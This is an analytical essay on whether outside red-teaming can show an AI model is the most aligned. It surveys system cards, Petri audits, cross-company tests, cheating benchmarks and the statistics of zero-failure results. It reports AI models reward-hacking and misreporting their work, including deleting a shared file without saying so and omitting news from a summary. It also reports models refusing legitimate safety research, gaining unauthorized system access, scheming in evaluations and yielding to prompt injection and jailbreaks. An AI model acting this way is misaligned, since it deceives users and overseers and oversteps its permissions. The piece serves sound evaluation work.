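# Third-party red-teaming as evidence that an AI model is the most aligned available

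## Claims of superior alignment and the outsiders who test them

Third-party red-teaming is testing in which people outside an AI company deliberately try to make the company's model misbehave. Companies cite it mostly as evidence that a new model is safe to release. A company may also rank its model above all others on alignment, as Anthropic did in November 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, described it as the most robustly aligned model Anthropic had released and, "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". Frontier models are the most capable ones of their day.

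Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, across situations, without deception, sabotage or harmful side effects. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is misaligned, and so is a chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion. A model may do one of these and never the other. Alignment differs from capability, which is what a model can do, and from the filters a company puts around a model to catch bad outputs.

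The term red-teaming comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. To red-team an AI model, a person can spend days typing hostile or tempting requests, or a second AI model can generate thousands of them. Developers report the results, along with those of their other tests, in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its risks and safeguards. The card for Opus 4.5 is 153 pages long.

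### What Anthropic offered for Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 says in its introduction that the model is "likely" the best-aligned frontier model in the industry, but in the alignment chapter Anthropic says only that it suspects this. More concretely, the *System Card* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behavior appeared lower than that of any other recent frontier model. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that third parties ran a few.

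The largest source of evidence was internal: Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. An auditor model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received a short written instruction describing a situation of concern. It then wrote the standing instructions that a business would give the model being tested, the user's messages and the fake results of any tools the model used, and it could rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the transcript on more than twenty measures, such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse and trying to preserve itself. About 600 instructions, run three times each, produced roughly 1,800 conversations per model. On the overall measure of misaligned behavior, Opus 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4.1 by more than 60% and also beat Claude Haiku 4.5, the previous best.

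All the models in that comparison were Claude models, and Anthropic described the audit as in many ways specific to them. To test other developers' models, Anthropic used an unfinished new version of Petri, its open-source toolkit, which works similarly but runs on any developer's models. Each model went through the same 362 investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as auditors. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the transcripts, and using graders from three companies is a sensible precaution against bias toward models from the same developer. A pre-final version of Opus 4.5 consistently led on the safety measures, with only two other Claude models close behind. This comparison, which Anthropic ran itself, is the card's main evidence for the words "by any developer".

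Anthropic's staff also read transcripts by hand, searched the training data and examined the model's internal activity. Some of their published findings were unflattering. In one test of an early version, the auditor gave the model invented search results reporting that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team (the researchers who study what happens inside a model) amid a scandal. The model had been told that the user would not see the raw results, and it wrote an upbeat summary of the field as though it had found no such news. The researchers traced this to training against prompt injection, an attack that hijacks an AI agent through instructions hidden in a web page, file or message. The training had apparently taught the model to ignore suspicious material without mentioning it. An outsider with only a chat window could have caught the omission but would have struggled to find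 the cause, so the internal work should not be discounted merely because it was internal.

There was much less outside evidence on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.5 for eight days, focusing on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. The institute found no sabotage, but the model often refused to help with safety research that it described as inappropriate or concerning, including work on reducing models' autonomy. The institute compared the model only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved similarly on both counts. It called its results "initial evidence" and noted that it had tried a limited set of scenarios and had not tested other routes to harm.

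The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model before release. Together, it and its British counterpart examined weapons-related capabilities, hacking capabilities, Anthropic's safeguards and misalignment, but the alignment chapter has a section of outside results only from the British body. The security firm Gray Swan ran a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, on which Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals.

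The outside test of alignment compared Opus 4.5 with one other Claude model, and the outside test that included rivals measured only resistance to attackers, which is one part of alignment. The comparison of general alignment across companies was Anthropic's own. The claim could still be true, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz broadly agreed with it in *Claude Opus 4.5* after reading the card. But a reader who accepts it is relying far more on Anthropic's measurements than on anyone else's.

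### Better than the last model, better than every rival, or safe enough

The Opus 4.5 card contains three claims that are easy to run together.

The easiest claim of superior alignment to support is that a model is better aligned than its predecessor, because the developer has both models and can run the same test on them under the same settings. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model equaled or beat Sonnet 5 on "most measures of alignment" in the behavioral audit. The claim identifies the test and the comparison model, and "most" implies that the new model did worse on some measures.

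Showing that a model is better aligned than every rival takes much more evidence. Someone has to run the same tests on every serious competing model, since a single untested one could be the best aligned. The claim also goes out of date quickly, because any competitor's next release can overturn it.

Whether a model is safe enough depends on how much harm it could do, what work people give it and who is watching, not on how it compares with other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this kind of argument. Its part on misalignment rests on eight claims, none of which requires the company's models to be better than OpenAI's or Google's. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

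Companies do use claims that a model is better aligned than an earlier one to support claims that it is safe. Anthropic did not carry out a full safety analysis of Opus 4.5. It had already published a detailed argument that Claude Opus 4 posed a low risk of sabotage. It noted that Opus 4.5 misbehaved less and concluded that it could make at least as strong a case for the new model. This reasoning is reasonable but limited, because Opus 4.5 was also more capable, as Anthropic acknowledged, and a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

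### How the wording has changed since

Five months later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but also wrote that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

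Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because the skilled guide takes them up harder mountains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses this analogy. "Best aligned" described how the model tends to behave and left open the total risk, which can rise even as behavior improves. Suppose an old model does something seriously wrong in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and a new one in 1 of every 10,000. If people give the new model five times as many tasks, they will see two and a half times as many incidents, and each may be worse because the model is more capable. In a separate risk report, Anthropic noted that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier Claude model,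 and that its skill at programming and hacking made it better at getting around restrictions.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model covered only models that Anthropic had released. Most customers could not use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. A company's best-aligned model may therefore not be the best-aligned one available to the public. In May 2026 Anthropic compared a later release, Claude Opus 4.8, with "our best-aligned model, Mythos Preview", and found the two similar on most alignment measures.

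In June, Anthropic brought back the comparison with rivals in the card for Claude Mythos 5, this time without a hedge. It placed the model roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, then wrote, "It shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers." This was the boldest wording of the series, although the model was not Anthropic's best on the company's own measures. In the next sentence, Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The launch page had a more modest claim, that the level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

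From July, Anthropic hedged differently, calling Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". "We suspect" expresses how sure the company is, whereas "on our automated behavioral audit" specifies what it measured. Readers can check the new qualifier more easily, but they can also more easily skip over it and remember only "most aligned model to date".

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it credited the model with the "best scores of any model to date" on the audit (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). "Any model" more likely means any model that Anthropic has put through its audit than any model from any company. In the same sentence, Anthropic described the audit as a suite that tests Claude. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, also reported the result as a comparison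 with recent Claude models over roughly 2,000 scenarios.

Near the top of the same launch page, Anthropic wrote that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, had tested Opus 5.5 before release. In the next sentence, it reported the model's record score on the alignment audit. METR's testing, at least, was unrelated to that score, though the placement could suggest a connection. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It tested the model's abilities on five tasks over ten business days and wrote that its summary did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

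The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests as a computer-using agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so the low refusal rate may partly reflect a decision to refuse less. Either way, a model can rank first on a company's main alignment test and last on another test that many people would also consider a measure of alignment.

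Over the same months, Anthropic became less confident in the "safe enough" claim. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. (On July 30 Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.) This is compatible with its announcement that summer of its most aligned model yet, for the reason given in the mountaineering analogy.

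The latest models in the line, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. The risk rating stayed at "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

All of these claims are Anthropic's. The same questions apply to any such claim from OpenAI, Google or xAI, but how well outsiders can answer them depends on what the company publishes. Mowshowitz complained that Google's short account of Gemini 3 Pro mentioned tests without giving their results, and found several cases of the same thing in Anthropic's much longer card for Opus 4.5. In *GPT 5.5*, he found that OpenAI's card for that model gave little information compared with Anthropic's, and the model's alignment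 seemed to him similar to that of earlier models. A long card shouldn't count against a company, since a competitor that publishes less gives its critics less to work with, but it also isn't evidence that the company's model is better aligned than one with a shorter card.

### Who the outsiders are

Auditors classify testing by who does it. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, the developer contracts an outside tester, and in third-party testing, strictly speaking, the outside tester has no such contract. In practice, people call both kinds of outside testing "third-party", which matters only when the question is whether the tester had a reason to go easy.

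Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can get access to a model before release and have no product to sell. Nonprofits such as METR often get early access too, under agreements with the developer. Some outsiders now work inside a company as embedded evaluators, with access that ordinary testers lack. Security firms such as Gray Swan specialize in attacking AI models, and their tests mostly measure what an attacker can make a model do. Many of the worries about deception and sabotage concern what a model might do with no attacker present, which these tests leave out.

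Rival developers are another group of outside testers. In the Petri comparison, Anthropic filled this role for every model it had not built. It had the skill and computing power to run the tests, but it also had an obvious interest in the result. Models from three companies did the grading, which partly addressed that concern, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios and the measures.

Independent researchers need no one's permission, but they usually get only what is available to the public. Some attack the models directly. Anthropic reports that thousands of expert red-teamers took part in the open competition from which Gray Swan drew its benchmark. Others analyze published documents. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) used figures from the Mythos 5.2 card to argue that Anthropic had offered almost no estimate of how much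 the model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. This criticism is useful and required no access to the model.

A single test can combine internal and external work. Anthropic produced some of its prompt-injection results on Opus 4.5 with an outside attack tool, made by Gray Swan. The UK institute built its sabotage tests on Petri, Anthropic's toolkit, with changes to make the scenarios more realistic. Neither arrangement is improper, but a test may be independent in only one respect: the people who run it, the tools they use or the choice of what to test.

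"Outsiders tested it" is therefore a modest fact, and "it is the most aligned model available" is a very strong conclusion. Getting from one to the other takes all of the following steps:

1. People outside the developer tested the model.
2. They had the version that customers use, with enough time and access to find serious faults if there were any.
3. They looked for misalignment, and not only for dangerous skills or weak defenses against attackers.
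4. They found few faults, or only mild ones.
5. The model behaves in ordinary use as it behaved in their tests.
6. Therefore the model is well aligned.
7. Equally searching tests of every rival model on offer found more faults, or worse ones.
8. Different kinds of fault fit on a single scale, so that a model which lies less but deletes more files has a definite place in the ranking.
9. Therefore the model is the most aligned available.

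## Whether models can be ranked on alignment at all

Suppose that testers had perfect measurements of every model on the market. To name the most aligned one, they would still have to decide whether a model that rarely lies but sometimes deletes files is better or worse than one that never deletes files but lies more often. Alignment covers several kinds of behavior, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. At least six come up regularly in tests:

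- The model refuses to help people do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon.
- It resists prompt injection, so a hidden line in an email can't redirect an agent that is sorting someone's inbox.
- It is honest about facts, about how sure it is and about what it has done.
- It doesn't secretly sabotage the work that people give it.
- It does tasks properly instead of gaming them. Researchers call the gaming "reward hacking": the model finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job.
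- It doesn't over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Refusing misuse conflicts with avoiding over-refusal, since the easiest way to make a model refuse more harmful requests is to make it refuse more requests of every kind. Other pairs of goals have no obvious connection. For example, a model that detects instructions hidden in a web page may still exaggerate how much of its work it finished.

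### Outright wins and weighted wins

Model A is better aligned than model B without qualification only if A is at least as good on every property and better on at least one, as measured by how often each model fails tests of that property. Economists call this Pareto dominance. When A dominates B, people who disagree completely about which failures matter most can still agree that A is the better model.

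If neither model dominates, the order depends on the weights. Take two invented models and two properties:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails prompt-injection tests | 2% | 5% |
| Fails honesty tests | 4% | 1% |
| Weighted score, 60% injection and 40% honesty | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Weighted score, 40% injection and 60% honesty | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Lower scores are better. With the first set of weights, A gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 and wins. With the second set, B wins, although neither model has changed. They tie at equal weights, so anyone who cares more about injection should prefer A, and anyone who cares more about honesty should prefer B.

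The weights must reflect how bad each failure is and how often the situation that could cause it arises. A company whose agent reads email from strangers all day has good reason to put most of the weight on prompt injection. That risk hardly exists for a company whose staff use the model to ask questions about internal documents, and its main worry is probably false answers. The two companies can therefore read the same test results correctly and buy different models.

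How often one model will beat the others on every property depends a good deal on how strongly the properties correlate, which tests can help measure. If six properties were unrelated and two models had an even chance on each, one of the two would win all six in only 1 comparison out of 32. With four equally matched models, one would lead on all six about once in 1,024 comparisons. If the properties always rose and fell together, some model would lead on all of them every time.

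For some behaviors, people don't agree on what counts as a failure. In a project described on Anthropic's alignment research blog, participants in the company's fellows program and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The researchers also found contradictions and ambiguities in the model specification they examined, the document that describes how a model should behave. Where a specification is ambiguous, a tester can record what each model did but has to choose an interpretation before marking any answer wrong.

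### Average or worst case, model or product

Even when ranking models on a single property, a tester has to decide how to combine results from different situations. Suppose model C misbehaves 1% of the time in each of ten situations, while model D never misbehaves in nine of them and misbehaves 8% of the time in the tenth. D has a better average (0.8% against 1%) but a much worse worst case (8% against 1%). The average is a sensible guide if the failures are small annoyances, but most people would prefer C if the tenth situation is the one in which the model can delete a company's records.

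The length of a conversation can also change how models rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for the networking company Cisco, first with single hostile messages and then with attacks that continued over several turns. Combining the two kinds of test ranked the models differently than either did alone. A customer service bot that strangers can argue with for an hour should be tested with multi-turn attacks.

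The tester also has to choose between testing the model alone and testing the product that customers use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, should tie on any test of the model itself, while Fable should do better on a test of whether the product helps with a biological weapon. Testing the product shows what customers will encounter. But a developer can improve a product's score by putting a stricter filter in front of an unchanged model, and the better score would not show what the model tends to do when the filter misses something.

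"Available" needs a definition too. It could include models that only selected partners can use, older versions still on sale and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A model may also have several settings, such as whether it reasons step by step before answering, that can change its behavior considerably. In practice, a ranking of all available models covers only the models and settings that someone had the time and money to test.

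### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI published its results that August in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025), which compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards for the tests, so the results are closer to a comparison of models than of products.

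All of these models are now old, but the exercise is still useful because the same six models went through tests of several properties. They finished in a different order on each:

| What OpenAI tested | How | Order of finish |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to higher-priority instructions | Attempts to extract a secret from the model's hidden instructions, and conversations in which the user pushes against those instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 level or nearly level on secrets; the Claude models slightly ahead of o3 in the conversations |
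| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly behind |
| Not making up facts | Questions about real people and short factual questions, without web access | The Claude models made the fewest errors but refused as many as 70% of the questions; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
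| Not scheming (deceiving or sabotaging to reach a goal) | 13 agent scenarios, 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 best; Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini worse |

In the test for made-up facts, the winner depends on the scoring. Counting only false statements puts the Claude models first, while counting correct answers favors o3, which gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models on the questions about people. OpenAI judged that GPT-4o did best on those questions. On the short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so much of the difference between them came from how willing they were to guess.

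The scheming results depended on how each model's rates were combined. OpenAI averaged each model's scheming rate over the 13 scenarios, but noticed that a few extreme scenarios could dominate the average, so it also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, schemed less than 5% of the time, and schemed less than 50% of the time. There was almost no difference between the two companies. Each had one reasoning model near the top and another near the bottom, which makes it hard to say that one company's models were better aligned than the other's.

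In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor and never give away the answer, then tried to talk it into doing so. Sonnet 4 and o3 performed best, and Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off beat Opus 4 with reasoning switched on by a wide margin. Sonnet 4 held out against appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a plea on behalf of a blind student, but often gave in when the user said that the rules had changed. o3 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Two models can therefore have similar scores on one narrow test and still be unsafe in different situations. The setup also affected the scores. When OpenAI put the tutoring rules in a "developer message", a channel for instructions that the Claude models lacked, GPT-4.1 went from one of the weaker performers to a score above 0.75 out of 1.

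In Anthropic's half of the exercise, too, neither company's models consistently came out ahead. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, but often found the other three OpenAI models a little more concerning than the two Claude models. Those three were willing to give detailed help with drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies flattered simulated users and sometimes endorsed their harmful decisions. The Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage in the SHADE-Arena test, though success presumably takes skill as well as willingness.

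Anthropic's tests put an OpenAI model ahead of Anthropic's own flagship, and OpenAI's tests put the Claude models first at keeping to instructions. OpenAI's result may overstate Claude's performance, because human red-teamers had found the hostile conversations by working on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to the others. Claude may therefore have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI warned against making "sweeping claims" from any of its results. The exercise left out models from Google and xAI, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out before the results did, and o3-pro, which didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

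### What Petri adds

Anthropic's Petri toolkit comes closer to a general comparison of alignment, because its judge models grade every transcript for many kinds of misbehavior. In the results Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 4.5, Claude models took the first three places.

Opus 4.5's consistent lead across the safety measures is fairly close to dominance over the models in the comparison, which is better evidence for a single ranking than a win on one weighted score. But all the measures came from the same investigations and graders, so an error in the scenarios or the grading could shift them all in the same direction, and judge models do not always agree. A model could also lead on every measure in a Petri audit and still be easier for a determined attacker to hijack, or more likely to refuse harmless requests, if the audit didn't test those things thoroughly.

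The ranking is also a year old. The companies have since replaced most of the models in it, so it doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.2 compares with GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. But outsiders can run Petri themselves. A rival that doubts the ranking can choose its own starting instructions and graders and check whether the order stays the same.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, launched a safety index on December 1, 2026. The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four of its five evaluations are adapted from public ones. The company developed the fifth, which checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

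The score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis includes the second rate because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It gives more weight to the first because of how serious the harms are. That is reasonable, but someone who needs a model for legitimate security research might well give more weight to the second.

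The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out subjects on which the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. This avoids much of the disagreement about what counts as a failure, but it also leaves out a large part of alignment, so a model that regularly lies to its users could still rank first. Artificial Analysis and its partners, who include Nvidia and Microsoft, drew up a wider list of risks, on which deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), "dark patterns" (manipulative design) and the whole area of bias are marked for the future.

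The index also tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate safety classifiers. This imitates a motivated attacker, who would have to use a closed model through a company's service but could run an open one privately. The approach makes sense for estimating misuse, but it can mislead when used to rank alignment, because a closed model may get credit for a filter that its developer runs in front of it. The launch chart showed 26 of 56 models. Artificial Analysis keeps a live leaderboard, so any ranking holds only for a particular day.

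The index ranks systems by how well they refuse. It covers two of the six properties, misuse and over-refusal, and accounts for the trade-off between them better than a plain refusal rate would.

### The December 2026 cheating rates

On the same day, Gray Swan launched a much broader set of rankings, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 model releases. Most press attention went to its test of reward hacking, which measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

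These are the cheating rates that Gray Swan and Faisal give, from best to worst:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
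| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all of the seven best models. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise, and a company choosing an agent to run unsupervised should take it seriously. Differences near the top are less certain. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which stretches nearly from GPT-6.2 Sol's score to that of the best Gemini 4 model. A model's age mattered about as much as its maker. Opus 5, which Anthropic had called its most aligned model to date based on its own audit in July, cheated more often than the best Gemini 4 model, which is several months newer.

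The two Claude models that tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark differed on a second one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on a test still in development. The two tests use different tasks, and peralice called the findings very tentative, so neither has to be wrong. But when one test shows a tie and another test of the same property shows a threefold difference, a buyer shouldn't read much into small differences on either. The UK AI Security Institute's results also suggest that cheating depends heavily on the task. All five frontier models that it tested on hacking tasks cheated, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

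The reward-hacking test covers 20 models, while Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54. It does not measure whether a model will help build a weapon or whether outsiders can hijack it. The tracker has separate benchmarks for these, and the ranking changes a great deal on one of them. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time when they had 15 attempts.

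A prompt-injection test by another company, PromptArmor, fits this result. PromptArmor says that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in saying so, since the statement advertises its attacks. Still, if it is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually hard to hijack, and its perfect scores elsewhere depended partly on which attacks people had tried. Gray Swan ran an earlier and much larger contest with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

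### The case for a single ranking

The tests have no single winner. Claude models came first in Petri, OpenAI's models cheated least in Gray Swan's test, and Google's were among the hardest to hijack. The results differ partly because the tests covered different models at different times. But the ranking also changed from one property to another within the 2025 cross-tests and within Gray Swan's tracker, each of which included several tests on overlapping sets of models.

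A single ranking could still make sense if the properties are correlated. We rank students by average grade, even though nobody is best at every subject, because students who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. If the same is true of models, an average over many tests measures something real, and the exact weights matter little.

There is some evidence for a common cause. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on fairly harmless cheating made it more willing to cheat in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training later became more seriously misaligned. Cawley's (2026) TechRadar headline on Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the same idea.

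Gray Swan's own numbers partly support it. The tracker's front page gives three results for each of three new models. The misuse columns show the chance that one attempt breaks through the safeguards:

| | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra beats Sol and Sol beats Neon in every column, so ranking them on these three measures requires no weights, though chemical and biological misuse are so alike that they should perhaps count as one. In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found a roughly similar grouping of companies when it estimated the cost of breaking four models' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, whereas breaking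 those on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore ahead of Google and xAI on safeguards, as they mostly were on cheating.

I find the correlation argument fairly convincing for telling good models from bad ones and weak for picking the best.

The training experiments show that making a model cheat more can make it worse in other ways. A ranking, however, requires that across different companies' models, those that cheat less are also better at everything else. Developers can break that link by working on one behavior at a time. Google's newest models seem to be an example, since they resist hijacking better than most rivals but cheat more than the leaders.

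peralice's results suggest that the link can also fail within one company. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on that benchmark, but on closer inspection it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much. In some runs that looked honest at first, the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. A buyer who took the low cheating rate as a sign of general honesty would have been wrong.

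Correlations also get weaker when models have similar scores. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's test run from 0.8% to 62.8%, and over that range a high rate probably indicates other problems. But a claim that one model is "most aligned" is about the six best models, which are within about three percentage points of each other. Differences in cheating that small are poor evidence about honesty or sabotage.

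The other defense of a single ranking is that buyers have to choose a model and few have time to read 17 benchmarks. That is true, but it only justifies a ranking for a particular buyer's purposes. Any buyer who chooses a model is putting weights on its properties, whether or not they write them down. A developer that announces a universal winner is choosing those weights for every buyer, even though a hospital and a software company have no reason to share a ranking.

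Buyers often don't need a full set of weights. They can first reject any model that fails badly on something they can't tolerate, which on Gray Swan's figures would rule out Grok 4.7 for most unsupervised work. Then they can check whether any remaining model beats the others on everything they care about. If none does, a rough judgment may be enough. To choose between models A and B in the example above, a buyer only has to decide whether prompt injection or dishonesty would do them more harm.

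## What a clean red-team result shows about one model

Every ranking of models starts from separate results for each model. Often, outside testers have tried to make a model misbehave and found no misbehavior. How reassuring that is depends on how often the same testers would find none in a bad model. Kaur (2026) approaches this question arithmetically in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

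Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calls the mathematics elementary and does not claim it is new. The central idea is a special case of a result published in a medical journal in 1983. Kaur's contribution is using it to work out, before a test begins, what a company may claim if the model passes.

### The likelihood ratio

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Either it is unsafe and does the prohibited thing in a share p_u of trials, or it is acceptable and does so in a smaller share p_s. The number of trials, such as test prompts, is n. An unsafe model gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p_u, and through all n trials with that probability multiplied by itself n times. The same goes for an acceptable model with p_s. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

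[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on the ratio of an unsafe model's chance of passing to an acceptable model's chance. If the ratio is 1, passing is no evidence at all. If it is 0.1, an acceptable model is ten times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio gives the updated odds. With a ratio of 0.1, even odds become 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

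A perfect red-team score is very weak evidence that a model is acceptable if even an unsafe model would rarely fail. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used public set of 520 hostile prompts. If an unsafe model has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt and an acceptable one 0.5%, the unsafe model has about a 0.5% chance of a perfect score and the acceptable one about 7%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.07, so someone who began at even odds should, after seeing a perfect score, think it about 93% likely that the model is acceptable. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the unsafe model gets a perfect score 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77%. The ratio is then 0.77, and the same person should think it only 56% likely that the model is acceptable.

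Kaur assumes that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports. Other gaps are just as reasonable, but they wouldn't change the conclusion about the second case, where the ratio would only fall to 0.59 even if the acceptable model never failed.

### The upper bound from zero failures

A tester can also leave out the two hypotheses and ask which failure rates a clean result rules out. Zero failures in 520 prompts gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. For n prompts with no failures, the exact upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

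Medical researchers call the shortcut the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends it for trials in which no patient had a bad reaction. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to AI models.

The bound is easy to publish and more informative than a statement that testers saw no harmful outputs. But it is only an upper limit on the failure rate, and a model whose rate is well below it can still fail too often. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing the 520-prompt test. If users sent that model a million such prompts a day, it would fail about 1,000 times. The same model would have a 12% chance of passing the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed, which has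 2,100 prompts.

### How the number of prompts grows

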